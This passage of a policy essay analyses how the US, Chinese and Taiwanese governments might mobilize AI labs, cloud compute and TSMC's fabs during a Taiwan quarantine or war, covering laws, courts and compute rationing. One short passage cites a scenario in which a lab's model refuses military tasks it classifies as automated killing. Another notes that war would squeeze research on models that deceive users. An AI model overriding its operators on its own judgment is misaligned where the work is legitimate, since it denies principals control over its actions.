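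The government could then offer loans with conditions. It took its stake in Intel without any crisis, and it went much further when it rescued General Motors in 2009. The Obama administration made the carmaker's chief executive resign, took about 61 percent of the company, and sold its last shares in December 2013. A loan to an AI company might require the company to give the Pentagon first claim on its chips, stop serving certain foreign customers, or accept a government director. Because the company would have agreed to these terms, it would have little to challenge in court.

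This route would give Washington more influence over data centers than over models, because the weakest borrowers would mostly own data centers. Congress might also refuse to fund a rescue of AI investors, which many voters would resent. The Federal Reserve could instead try to calm the markets with general lending that brought the government no shares.

### Why governments might hold back

The most likely Taiwan crisis, a quarantine, may also be the least likely to lead to government control of AI development. CSIS judged a quarantine more feasible for China, and more likely in the near term, than a blockade or an invasion. In *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also expects Xi to prefer steps short of war. Blanchette and Brands's *Not Just Boots on the Beach* describes how China could use deception, confusion and small steps to change Taiwan's status before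 Washington had agreed on a response.

If China inspected cargo at one port for a week while chips still left by air, U.S. officials would have little reason to take anyone's computing power. In 2021 they left the chip market alone even while car factories stood idle for lack of chips. Emergency orders might frighten investors more than the inspections had. Beijing might also see the orders as preparation for war, and Trump has been trying to improve relations with Xi. Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang, an expert on relations between China and Taiwan, told Wu and Lai that Taiwan "isn't a core issue" for the administration.

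But a government that hesitates to confront China's coast guard may still be willing to give orders to domestic companies. The Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its release, without any foreign crisis. By demanding information and limiting chip exports, a president could look active without sending ships. A quarantine would therefore probably lead to those two measures and many phone calls between officials and companies, while the labs and cloud companies continued to decide whom to serve. That could change within days if China began turning back gas tankers, because Taiwan's gas would last only about a week and a half.

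## A war over Taiwan between the United States and China

If American and Chinese forces fought over Taiwan, the US government would want far more from AI companies than it does in peacetime, but it could get most of it through contracts and priority-rated orders. Seizure would make sense mainly against a company that refused an order. The case for stronger government control would depend on how much computing the military needed and how long the war lasted.

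### What the military would want

The war with Iran gives some idea of the demand. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and uses AI to identify possible targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a May *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had helped the military strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said coordinating targets across the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks. Stanley was defending his own program and gave no figures on mistakes, so the testimony is better evidence of speed than of accuracy.

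Intelligence agencies want this help because they collect far more data than people can review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of images from one satellite company.

Planning is a newer use of Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September the military was also using it for logistics, readiness and supply chains, but that the Iran war had exposed a need for better planning 90 days ahead. Such planning would be even more necessary in a campaign across the Pacific.

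The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. In a war, the government would want to use the same capability to find weaknesses in American power grids, ports and hospitals, so that their owners could fix them before China found them.

There is less evidence on weapons design. Stanley described one project to develop drone swarms and another to simulate new tactics, but reported no results from either.

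The government would also want to keep China from obtaining American AI. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Even if that is overstated, labs have a weak incentive to defend themselves. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* points out that a lab that pays for enough security to stop China's best hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't.

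Data centers would also need protection. Stanley said that Iranian drones and missiles had attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

### How much computing that takes

In the first 38 days of the Iran war, the military's daily use of AI rose to about 45 times its earlier level and peaked at 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank. This probably didn't take many chips. Twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. If an H100 chip handled only 100 tokens a second, a deliberately low guess, the military would have needed about 2,300 of them.

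A war with China that used 100 times as many tokens would need about 230,000 chips. In the earlier example, the five biggest American cloud companies would own about 28 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. If 20 million of those were in the United States, the military would need about 1 percent of them. The token count leaves out training, and probably much of the work of analyzing video, so the military would need more chips than this.

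Yet DefenseScoop reported in May that Stanley has called compute the thing that keeps him up at night. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them. This is probably because it can't run secret work on just any commercial chip, and it is shorter of secure data centers than of chips.

The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the Pentagon to fix this in advance by setting up a Strategic Compute Reserve. The government would inspect and certify commercial data centers in peacetime and agree on terms for using them in a war, much as airlines already promise it aircraft for emergencies. Lehane of OpenAI compares the idea to the government's oil reserve. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a similar arrangement for national crises in general. With such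 agreements in place, officials would have much less need to compel anyone.

### The first weeks

At the start of a war, the military would mostly run models it already had. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users by May. Stanley said his office could award some contracts in as little as 45 days, and extending an existing contract should take less time. If a cloud company had no spare capacity, the Pentagon could place a priority-rated order.

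To deny American AI to China, the Commerce Department could send labs the kind of export-control letter it sent Anthropic in June 2026. Officials could begin to protect model weights by lending labs counterintelligence staff and requiring better security for defense work. If every lab had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind by complying.

A model might refuse some military requests. In jhallard's scenario, the Pentagon gets a lab's newest model without the disputed contract terms, but the model refuses tasks it classifies as part of automated killing. The easiest remedy would be to use another lab's model, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Ordering the lab to retrain the model would be slower and have a much weaker legal basis.

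Taking a copy of the model wouldn't help the government for long either. jhallard estimates that the copy would stop being the best model available within a quarter. A government that wanted the best AI throughout a war would need the lab to keep working for it.

### The first year

After about three months, the last chips shipped from Taiwan would be in use and few new ones would follow. The Pentagon could then issue rated orders for the output of U.S. chip plants. It would also want labs to adapt models to Chinese equipment and local dialects, and could arrange this through contracts with engineers who had security clearances.

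If a war started soon, the Pentagon's own data centers might not be ready. Its "AI Arsenal" plan includes sites of more than 100 megawatts for training models on secret data, but new infrastructure normally takes the Pentagon three to five years. Stanley wants to speed this up and use commercial capacity in the meantime, so in such a war the military would be competing with other customers for the same machines.

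By the end of the year, companies would have about half the compute they had planned for. Officials might then want to allocate the available compute to particular uses. They might also want the labs to combine their training runs, and could encourage that by giving compute only to a joint project. They would have a reason to seize a data center only if its owner refused a lawful order and no other site could do the work.

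### What a war adds to the president's powers

The Defense Production Act needs no war at all. Several other laws become available, or more useful, as war approaches.

| Power | What triggers it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure under the Selective Service Act | A firm fails to fill a compulsory military order | Run a chip plant |
| Seizure under the industrial mobilization law | The same refusal, when war has begun or is imminent | Run a chip plant |
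| Section 706: priority for messages | The United States is at war | Put military traffic first |
| Section 706: wire networks | The president proclaims war or a threat of war | Close or run network sites |
| Section 706: radio | The same, or another national emergency | Close or run satellite links |
| Patent secrecy orders | Risk to national security; war or emergency extends them | Keep inventions secret |
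| Alien Enemies Act | Declared war, or an invasion or incursion | Detain or remove Chinese citizens |

The two seizure laws differ mainly in speed. Under the Selective Service Act (*Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code), an order worth more than $25 million has to wait through 60 days of a congressional session, and either house can block it. At $30,000 a chip, an order for more than about 830 chips would exceed that limit. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision has no such wait, so it would be more useful early in a war.

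Under both laws, refusing an order carries up to three years in prison, and the government must pay fair rent for a plant it takes. Both were written with factories in mind, so a cloud company could argue that computing time is a service and not one of the "materials" or "supplies" they mention.

Section 706 of the Communications Act comes from the power President Wilson used to take over radio in 1917. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency", but under the U.S. Code, an emergency without a threat of war is enough only for radio. Government control of wire networks must end within six months of the end of the war or threat. An owner who rejects the president's offer of compensation gets 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

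Section 706 would let a president cut a data center off from its customers. The legal case for using it to run the data center would be weak, because the section covers communication facilities and a data center mostly does computation.

The government has less power over people. No existing law would let it keep a civilian researcher at a lab, and Congress would have to pass a new law to restart the draft. But according to jhallard, a meaningful share of lab employees hold visas or dual citizenship, so the government could steer them toward cooperative labs by speeding up some visa renewals or requiring security clearances. Removing Chinese citizens might reduce spying, but the labs could also lose some of their best researchers.

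Patent secrecy orders can last until a year after hostilities end, but secrecy terms in defense contracts would reach more of a lab's work.

#### Would Congress declare war?

Congress has declared war 11 times, in five wars, most recently on June 5, 1942, against Romania. Since then it has authorized the use of force instead, or presidents have acted without its approval. An authorization does not automatically bring any of the standby powers into effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. Most of those powers require only a state of war or a national emergency, and the president can declare an emergency alone. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

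Congress would be most likely to declare war if China struck American territory such as Guam, since presidents in the 20th century asked for a declaration only after attacks or threats to American rights. Otherwise a declaration seems unlikely. In either case it would make little difference to AI companies, since the Alien Enemies Act is the only power in the table that a declaration would clearly strengthen. It would help the government in court, though, because judges have sometimes read "war" in a law to mean declared war.

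### Dividing a fixed stock of compute

Officials allocating chips would have to choose between uses that are all worthwhile. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and can add almost none. The military wants 4 million of them. Critical civilian services, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, need an extra million to defend themselves against cyberattacks. The table shows three ways to find the chips, in millions. All figures are invented.

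| Use | Before the war | Protect training | Protect business | Share the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Critical civilian | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Other commercial | 9.9 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Training and research | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Time for a 90-day training run | 90 days | 90 days | 232 days | 124 days |

If officials protected training, American models would keep improving, but ordinary businesses would lose half their compute, which would damage the economy that pays for the war. If they protected business instead, a new model would take two and a half times as long to train. That delay would hardly matter if they expected the war to end within months, because even a model that began training on the first day might not be ready in time. In a long war, they would worry more about China catching up.

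The second option would also make pooling chips attractive. If four labs had split the original 8 million chips equally, each would have had 2 million, and one combined project would have 3.1 million even after the cut. Frontier training could therefore speed up while total training compute fell by 61 percent, but only if three of the labs gave up their own projects.

At $2 per chip per hour, the military's extra 3.9 million chips would cost about $68 billion a year, more than twice the Pentagon's request for AI supercomputers. The hourly price would probably rise in a shortage.

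Real chips are also less interchangeable than the table suggests. Some are poorly connected for training, and many are in buildings that can't handle secret data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) adds that military networks already use the same commercial servers and power as industry, so an official who cut "commercial" use could accidentally disrupt a military supplier.

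The result depends most on the military's share. Four million chips is more than 1,700 times the estimate for the Iran war's peak. The military might want that many if it trained its own large models and continuously ran huge numbers of AI agents in cyber operations. If it needed only 1 million, the other users would lose about 11 percent of their compute, and higher prices could probably reduce demand enough to avoid rationing.

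### Reasons to doubt a takeover

If contracts gave the military what it wanted in the Iran war, they might do so again in a war over Taiwan. Labs and cloud companies want the business, and most would want the United States to win. Contracts work less well when every chip is in use, because a cloud company that voluntarily breaks its promises to other customers can be sued, while a rated order protects it from those lawsuits. Some companies might therefore ask to be compelled, and the government could gain extensive formal control with little conflict.

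Munitions might also take priority, as they did in the Iran war. Haddick (2024), in *Mobilizing and Equipping*, recommends a narrow mobilization for a war with China, built around bombers, missiles, drones and satellites. He estimates that expanding production would cost an extra $7.5 billion a year. His list does not include AI labs, and he warns that mobilizing too broadly can weaken a country, as he thinks it did during the Vietnam War.

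But missile plants and AI labs need mostly different workers and equipment, so the government could give orders to both. Wartime priorities also change. President Roosevelt did not settle on a comprehensive production plan until late November 1942, almost a year after the United States entered the Second World War. Haddick's argument for tailoring is stronger against a general takeover than against a few orders for compute.

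A short war could end before most controls took effect. Chips already in transit would cover the first three months, and a large order under the Selective Service Act might still be waiting for Congress. In that case, the government would probably use only contracts, export limits and some rated orders.

But Haddick expects a long war. He argues that wars are hard to stop, and that if a landing on Taiwan failed, Chinese leaders might keep fighting by blockading the island, partly because they could lose power by admitting defeat. Even after a truce, both sides would rearm. The chip shortage would also outlast a short war if the fighting had destroyed Taiwan's fabs.

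The most serious objection to seizing a lab is that the people who make it valuable might leave, though fewer probably would in a war. Their bargaining power may also be shrinking. jhallard notes that labs are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can't function if they leave, but one run by 15 executives and many automated systems would be more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government knows how to handle. If this argument is right, a takeover would get easier with time, and a war in 2030 might lead to more government control than the same war in 2027.

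The government doesn't have to buy an AI company to control it in wartime. It pays the usual price for a rated order and rent for a seized plant. Buying Anthropic would cost far more than necessary to get some computing and a model. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion when it went public in November 2026, roughly twice the $863 billion that Haddick gives for the entire US defense budget in fiscal 2024. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would rent for about $1.75 billion a year, one-thousandth of Anthropic's value.

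A seized model would be much harder to price. The owner could argue that the government had destroyed its lead over competitors, especially if a rival received a copy. That claim could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives officials another reason to leave the model with the lab and order services from it.

### Would the courts accept full mobilization?

Ward (2025), a Pentagon official writing in a National Defense University Press journal, doubts that the government can count on the courts. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in early 2027 in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to make the largest weapons makers prioritize new systems over older ones and foreign orders. The companies sue, and the mobilization stalls while the courts decide.

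Ward's main concern is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for government actions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in 2022 and has used it to reject broad readings of old laws, including the one behind President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. From that case, Ward infers that an action costing $50 billion might be "major". In the allocation example, officials take 4.9 million chips from commercial use or training. At $2 per chip per hour, that computing is worth about $86 billion a year.

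In 2024 the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. Judges would therefore decide for themselves whether the Commerce Department's rules on rated orders match the Defense Production Act.

Ward overstates the uncertainty in two places. He treats the *Youngstown* steel case as a ruling on the Defense Production Act, which it was not. He also calls it an open question whether a company is liable when a rated order keeps it from filling other orders, although an appeals court sided with the supplier in the Eastern Air Lines case.

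The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling gives Ward's argument some support. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", and that foreign affairs don't create one either. But only two other justices joined him on the doctrine, according to Reason (2026). The three liberal justices in the majority reached the same result without relying on it. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

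The wording of the Defense Production Act also helps the government, because it expressly authorizes priorities and allocation, whereas the emergency law behind the tariffs never mentions tariffs. In a war with China, a court would probably uphold rated orders for chips and computing. It might not let the president use the same words to merge the labs or to decide what their models may say.

Ward's stronger point is that "a mobilization delayed by years of litigation is a failed one." However, a lawsuit delays an order only if a judge suspends it, and judges are reluctant to do that during a war, as Anthropic found in April 2026. A company might have to obey for months before learning that the order was illegal.

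Ward recommends that the Pentagon tell Congress what it would do in a general mobilization, and that Congress write clear authority for those steps into the act. Legislating before a war would also let Congress set limits, such as forbidding the government to take a lab's model when an order for services would be enough.

### What the war would do to AI

The chip shortage would slow training at most labs, and sabotage could slow it further. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that AGI could be significantly delayed if each side did enough damage to the other's AI industry. But a pooled project could move faster than any single lab had before the war, and military uses of existing models would spread quickly.

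If leaders decided during the war that AI was decisive, there would be "little room for safety research", let alone cooperation between the two countries, according to the same essay. Researchers on secret projects would publish less, and outside experts without clearances could no longer test the most important models. Safety research would also have to compete with the training of new models for a much smaller supply of compute. An official who had to choose would probably pick a better model for finding Chinese submarines over a study of how a model might deceive its users.

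Central control could also make restraint easier. In a commercial race, a lab that pauses a risky training run may lose ground to its rivals. An agency that allocated all the large blocks of compute could stop such runs throughout the country, and better protection for model weights would make China less likely to steal the model and continue the work. The agency would answer to one government instead of to several companies' investors.

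But that government would be at war and afraid that China would get ahead. It would have the power to slow AI down but little desire to use it, and secrecy would leave fewer people in a position to object. Restraint seems more plausible after a ceasefire. To ration compute during the war, officials would have had to learn where the country's large stocks of chips were and what they were being used for. If the United States and China later wanted to agree on limits to AI training, they would need much the same information to check that each side was complying.

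## How China and Taiwan could mobilize their own AI and chip firms

In a war, China's government would have broader legal power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. But it already steers Chinese AI companies closely, so it would seldom need to take them over. Taiwan's government has narrower powers, and it faces harder decisions because China might capture TSMC's fabs.

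### China's mobilization law

China passed its National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010 and revised it on August 28, 2026. The new version took effect on October 1. Under the official text, in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the Standing Committee of the national legislature decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. Xi Jinping is president, chairs the commission and leads the Communist Party, so these procedures would hardly restrain him.

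China's National Defense Mobilization Law allows mobilization in response to a threat, even without a war. The old version already applied to threats to sovereignty and security, according to the Library of Congress (2010), although Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) suggests that the revision may let China use the law short of war. The revision adds threats to China's "development interests", which a Taiwanese comparison of the two versions, 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), interprets as including technology supply chains. On that reading, an American cutoff of chips could justify mobilization before any fighting began.

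The last two rows of the table are based on the April draft, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), and the rest on the final law. The uses in the last column are guesses.

| Part of the law | What it allows | Possible use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Officials collect data on firms' resources, even in peacetime | Count chips and data centers |
| Priority supply | Suppliers of equipment, technology, data and software must serve military producers first | Move cloud computing to weapons makers |
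| Requisition | The government uses property temporarily, then returns it | Borrow a data center |
| Expropriation | The government takes ownership | Keep the data center |
| Defense service | Officials assign adults to support the armed forces | Assign engineers to military networks |
| Special measures | Officials control industries such as telecoms and information networks, and restrict movement | Limit who can use a model |

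Expropriation attracted the most attention abroad. The Institute for the Study of War says it replaces requisition, but the final law has both. Expropriation is also not entirely new, since the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provided for compensation in cases of "expropriation or requisition".

Companies have some protection under the revised law, on which a district of Nanjing briefed local business leaders in November (紫牛新闻, *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读*, 2026). Officials must register what they requisition, give the owner a receipt, return the property promptly and pay fair compensation for damage and direct losses. The exemptions cover household necessities and the essentials of places such as care homes, but don't list data centers. A lab could claim for a damaged server, but "direct losses" might not include losing customers while the military was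 using it.

The revised law does not name AI or computing power in its articles on data and new technology. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 佟 (2026) interviewed two Chinese experts about the law for a military newspaper. Xu Kui, a professor at the National Defense University, included AI among the "emerging fields" in which the law directs the state to develop mobilization forces. Li Weihai, dean of the School of National Security at China University of Political Science and Law, said mobilization now extends to data and the dispatch of computing power. Neither can give a binding interpretation, but the government would probably agree with them.

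China also has more power over people than the United States does. The April draft requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense service if called, and it lets officials waive the age limits for people with special technical skills. Under the final law, reservists selected for call-up need permission to leave the area where they are registered.

China's new mobilization law might also let the government take over foreign companies. Yang Tai-yuan, who heads a Taiwanese security association, called the law a "blank check" to take any company operating in China, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, compares the law with Moscow's takeovers of Danone and Carlsberg and urges companies to reduce their exposure before any mobilization order. TSMC is among the companies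 operating in China, with a plant in Nanjing that makes older chips.

Even with these powers, China would find it hard to put civilian firms to military use quickly. It makes about 70 percent of the world's drones. But Domino Theory cites researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology who estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs, mostly because of this difficulty.

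### Steering in peacetime

The Cairo Review distinguishes a takeover, in which the state seizes a lab, from steering, in which the lab stays private but officials shape what it does. China has many ways to steer:

- **Party bodies and small stakes:** Company law requires firms to make room for Communist Party organizations. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a board seat.
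- **Licensing:** Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion.
- **Compute:** The state can favor some labs when it supplies computing power. China's new five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has a chapter on the supply of compute, algorithms and data.
- **Procurement:** Government agencies and state-owned companies are large customers, and can choose labs that cooperate.
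- **Travel and foreign sales:** In 2025 American newspapers reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore.

The measures on compute would be especially useful in a war. The Cairo Review notes that the five-year plan also covers government purchases of computing services and the national "monitoring and dispatch" of computing power. With a system for sending work to data centers with spare capacity, officials would also know where that capacity is. The US government would have to gather that information after a crisis began.

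In The Cairo Review's account, Beijing would consider harder measures under five conditions:

1. One lab or model becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
3. A war or acute crisis breaks out over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
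5. Labs escape control over their compute, for example by using data centers abroad.

Even then, it predicts that the government would compel access to models and issue direct instructions before any takeover. Only two of the five conditions mention a crisis or another country's progress, so a takeover in China, as in the United States, could easily happen without a war.

The Cairo Review's main argument against a takeover is that it could ruin the lab. Leading Chinese labs depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers and open exchange with outside researchers. A lab that lost its best people and had to report to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Officials seem to understand this, because their policy documents emphasize pay, research talent and support for private firms.

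jhallard raised the same objection to seizing an American lab, but it is weaker for China in wartime. Chinese researchers could not easily move to a competitor in California, and officials could stop many of them from leaving the country. Those who stayed could still work slowly or badly. Compute would also be scarcer, because a war would cut off foreign chips and China makes few AI chips of its own. The government would therefore have a strong reason to decide which labs got chips but little reason to run the labs itself.

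### Taiwan's mobilization law

Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act, passed in 2001, mainly covers planning. It separates a peacetime "readiness" stage from an "implementation" stage, which begins when the president orders general or partial mobilization because of war or another emergency.

In the readiness stage, ministries prepare eight kinds of plan, including ones for the economy, labor, and science and technology. They stockpile some goods and survey important materials, factories, equipment, and people with special technical skills. During exercises, officials can requisition property and the people who operate it, but must pay compensation. The government can therefore survey TSMC's resources and plan how to use them, but it cannot run the company's fabs in peacetime.

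In a war, the Taiwanese government's strongest powers would come from an emergency decree under the constitution. The president can issue one with the cabinet's approval but must submit it to the legislature within ten days, and it lapses if legislators reject it. Opposition parties have held a legislative majority since 2024. They would be unlikely to reject a decree during an invasion, but they might during a quarantine, when they could accuse the government of making the crisis worse. In early 2023, the Defense Ministry withdrew a proposal for wider powers under the All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act after critics attacked its provisions on the media and students.

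A decree could direct electricity to TSMC's fabs, reserve some of their output for Taiwan's weapons and keep key engineers at work. Keeping engineers at work might matter most, because many of TSMC's male engineers are military reservists, and a general call-up could take them from the fabs just when the government wanted production to continue.

### What would happen to TSMC in an invasion?

Taiwan has not published a plan for TSMC if China invades. Proposals to destroy the fabs or evacuate engineers come mostly from Americans and other outsiders, and Taiwanese officials have publicly rejected destroying the fabs.

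| Option | Where it comes from | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep producing | The default if nobody orders otherwise | The fabs need power, imported supplies and foreign support |
| Disable machines remotely | A capability that Bloomberg reported in 2024 | It might not stop China from repairing them eventually |
| Destroy the fabs | Outside proposals | It would hurt Taiwan and might not deter China |
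| Evacuate engineers | Outside proposals and reported US contingency planning | Many might be unable or unwilling to leave |

In the best-known proposal for destroying Taiwan's fabs, a 2021 article in a US Army journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan should threaten to destroy them itself to make an invasion less attractive. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt this would work, because Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons and would probably invade anyway. Carrying out the threat could demoralize the Taiwanese and let China pose as the side that had tried to save the industry. It might also give the United States less reason to fight for the island.

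In May 2023 Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. He was responding to an American congressman who had mentioned the idea of threatening to destroy TSMC.

Yadav and Reason think quiet sabotage would be more credible, for example of photomasks, the patterned plates that transfer a chip's design onto a wafer. They say Taiwan seems to prefer this, citing a 2022 remark by Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, that even if China seized the "golden hen", TSMC, it "won't be able to lay golden eggs". But Chen was arguing that nobody needed to destroy TSMC, because its fabs could not keep making advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had made much the same point that summer.

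The fabs' most advanced lithography machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Yadav and Reason write that the machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely.

If the chipmaking machines have a shutdown switch, someone would have to decide when to use it. TSMC might wait too long to try to save its business, while Washington might want to shut the machines down before Taiwan had given up defending them. The Dutch government would have a say over ASML. Ukraine's experience with Starlink suggests that the governments involved should settle this in advance. Taiwan's government would have good reason to want the final decision.

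The organizers of an evacuation would have to identify which of TSMC's tens of thousands of employees were irreplaceable, then persuade them to leave, perhaps without their relatives. Yadav and Reason consider an evacuation unlikely. But some TSMC engineers already work in Arizona, and the company could send more there during a long crisis without announcing an evacuation. The Taiwanese government might object, because each departure would make the island's fabs harder to run and could look like a loss of confidence.

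### How each side reads the other

Preparations that one government considers sensible can look like plans for war to another. A Taiwanese official said China had revised its mobilization law to help Xi achieve "national unification", according to Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026). *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in China's state-run Global Times, replied that stronger Chinese defenses make the region safer. But the same editorial, as Domino Theory quotes it, also warned supporters of Taiwan's independence of a "sword of Damocles".

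The Cairo Review describes a similar problem with AI. Chinese analysts treat Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the presence of its engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a private lab's values limit the state. Many American analysts assume that Chinese labs are effectively nationalized, though The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved with the military, while American labs openly work with theirs. American executives add to the suspicion when they compare AI with nuclear weapons, because Beijing may take their statements as a sign of what the US government intends.

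Suspicion could make each government tighten control because the other has. How much this matters depends on how strongly they react. Suppose that each unit of new control in one country leads to 0.3 units in the other. One unit in Washington produces 0.3 in Beijing, which produces another 0.09 in Washington, and so on. Washington ends up with about 1.1 units, hardly more than it started with. If each government's reaction is 0.8, Washington ends up with about 2.8. (Real measures don't come in equal units, but the difference between weak and strong reactions would remain.)

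So far China and the United States seem to have reacted only weakly to each other, and each had its own reasons to want more control. China's revision of its mobilization law grew out of reforms that the Communist Party ordered in 2019, according to 佟, long before Washington's disputes with Anthropic. Those disputes were about contract terms and a flaw in a model's safeguards, and Chinese mobilization had no apparent part in either.

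In a crisis, American and Chinese officials would have only days to interpret each other's actions. If Washington began counting AI chips and issuing priority-rated orders during a quarantine of Taiwan, Beijing might conclude that the United States was preparing to fight, and mobilize China's data centers in response. China could redirect a lab's computing power with a few private instructions, and if American officials could not tell whether it had done so, they might assume that it had.

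## Whether wartime controls have outlasted their wars

A government that took control of AI firms in a war over Taiwan might keep some of that control afterwards. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from the economist Robert Higgs, whose 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* tried to explain why the US government had grown so much since 1900. Higgs argued that the government expanded quickly in wars and depressions and then shrank only part of the way back, a pattern called the ratchet effect.

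In Higgs's account, voters want the government to act in a crisis, and officials get powers that Congress would ordinarily refuse them. They give up many of these powers when the crisis passes. But some of the laws remain, along with the court rulings that upheld them, and people who are used to a bigger government object less the next time. In a summary for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs notes that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. He also gives public attitudes great weight. The F. A. Hayek Program stresses that Higgs did not think a crisis was enough by itself to expand government, and that the depression of the 1890s produced no comparable expansion because most political leaders still opposed one.

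Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to compel. Power matters most for AI, because the federal government could ration most American compute through orders to a few cloud companies without spending much money.

### What the spending record shows

It would count against the ratchet if governments returned after a crisis to the path they were already on, or if governments grew just as much in countries that avoided the crisis. Higgs's summary gives government spending as a percentage of GDP, which allows a rough test.

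| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| Japan | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 |

Between 1913 and 1920, Britain's figure rose by 13.5 percentage points, while the figure for Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, rose by half a point. That fits the ratchet, although Britain was still paying for the war in 1920. But by 1960, Britain was 19.5 points above its 1913 level and Sweden 20.6. In this comparison, war affected the timing of government growth more than its size. Japan's figure fell between 1937 and 1960, after defeat and an occupation that dismantled its armed forces.

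Econlib (2014) quotes a critique of Higgs's account in which the economist Tyler Cowen cited Sweden. Cowen also pointed out that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Other critics think Higgs's politics shaped the account too much and that it neglects rival explanations.

Statistical studies give the ratchet some support. In 1985 the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson examined long records of spending and taxes in several great powers. They modelled each year's figure from earlier ones to estimate whether a war had changed spending or taxes temporarily or permanently. The largest wars tended to have permanent effects, while smaller ones mostly did not. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies in the First World War with countries that did not, and found that top income tax rates rose much more in the first group.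 They attribute this to a demand for fairness, with the rich expected to pay more if ordinary men had to fight. A war over Taiwan that relied on professional sailors and pilots might create less of that demand.

Higgs replies to the critics that spending does not measure the government's scope and power. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always point to whichever measure went up. Federal employment gives the theory little support. It rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, according to the Independent Institute, while the country's population more than doubled.

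### Emergencies that nobody ends

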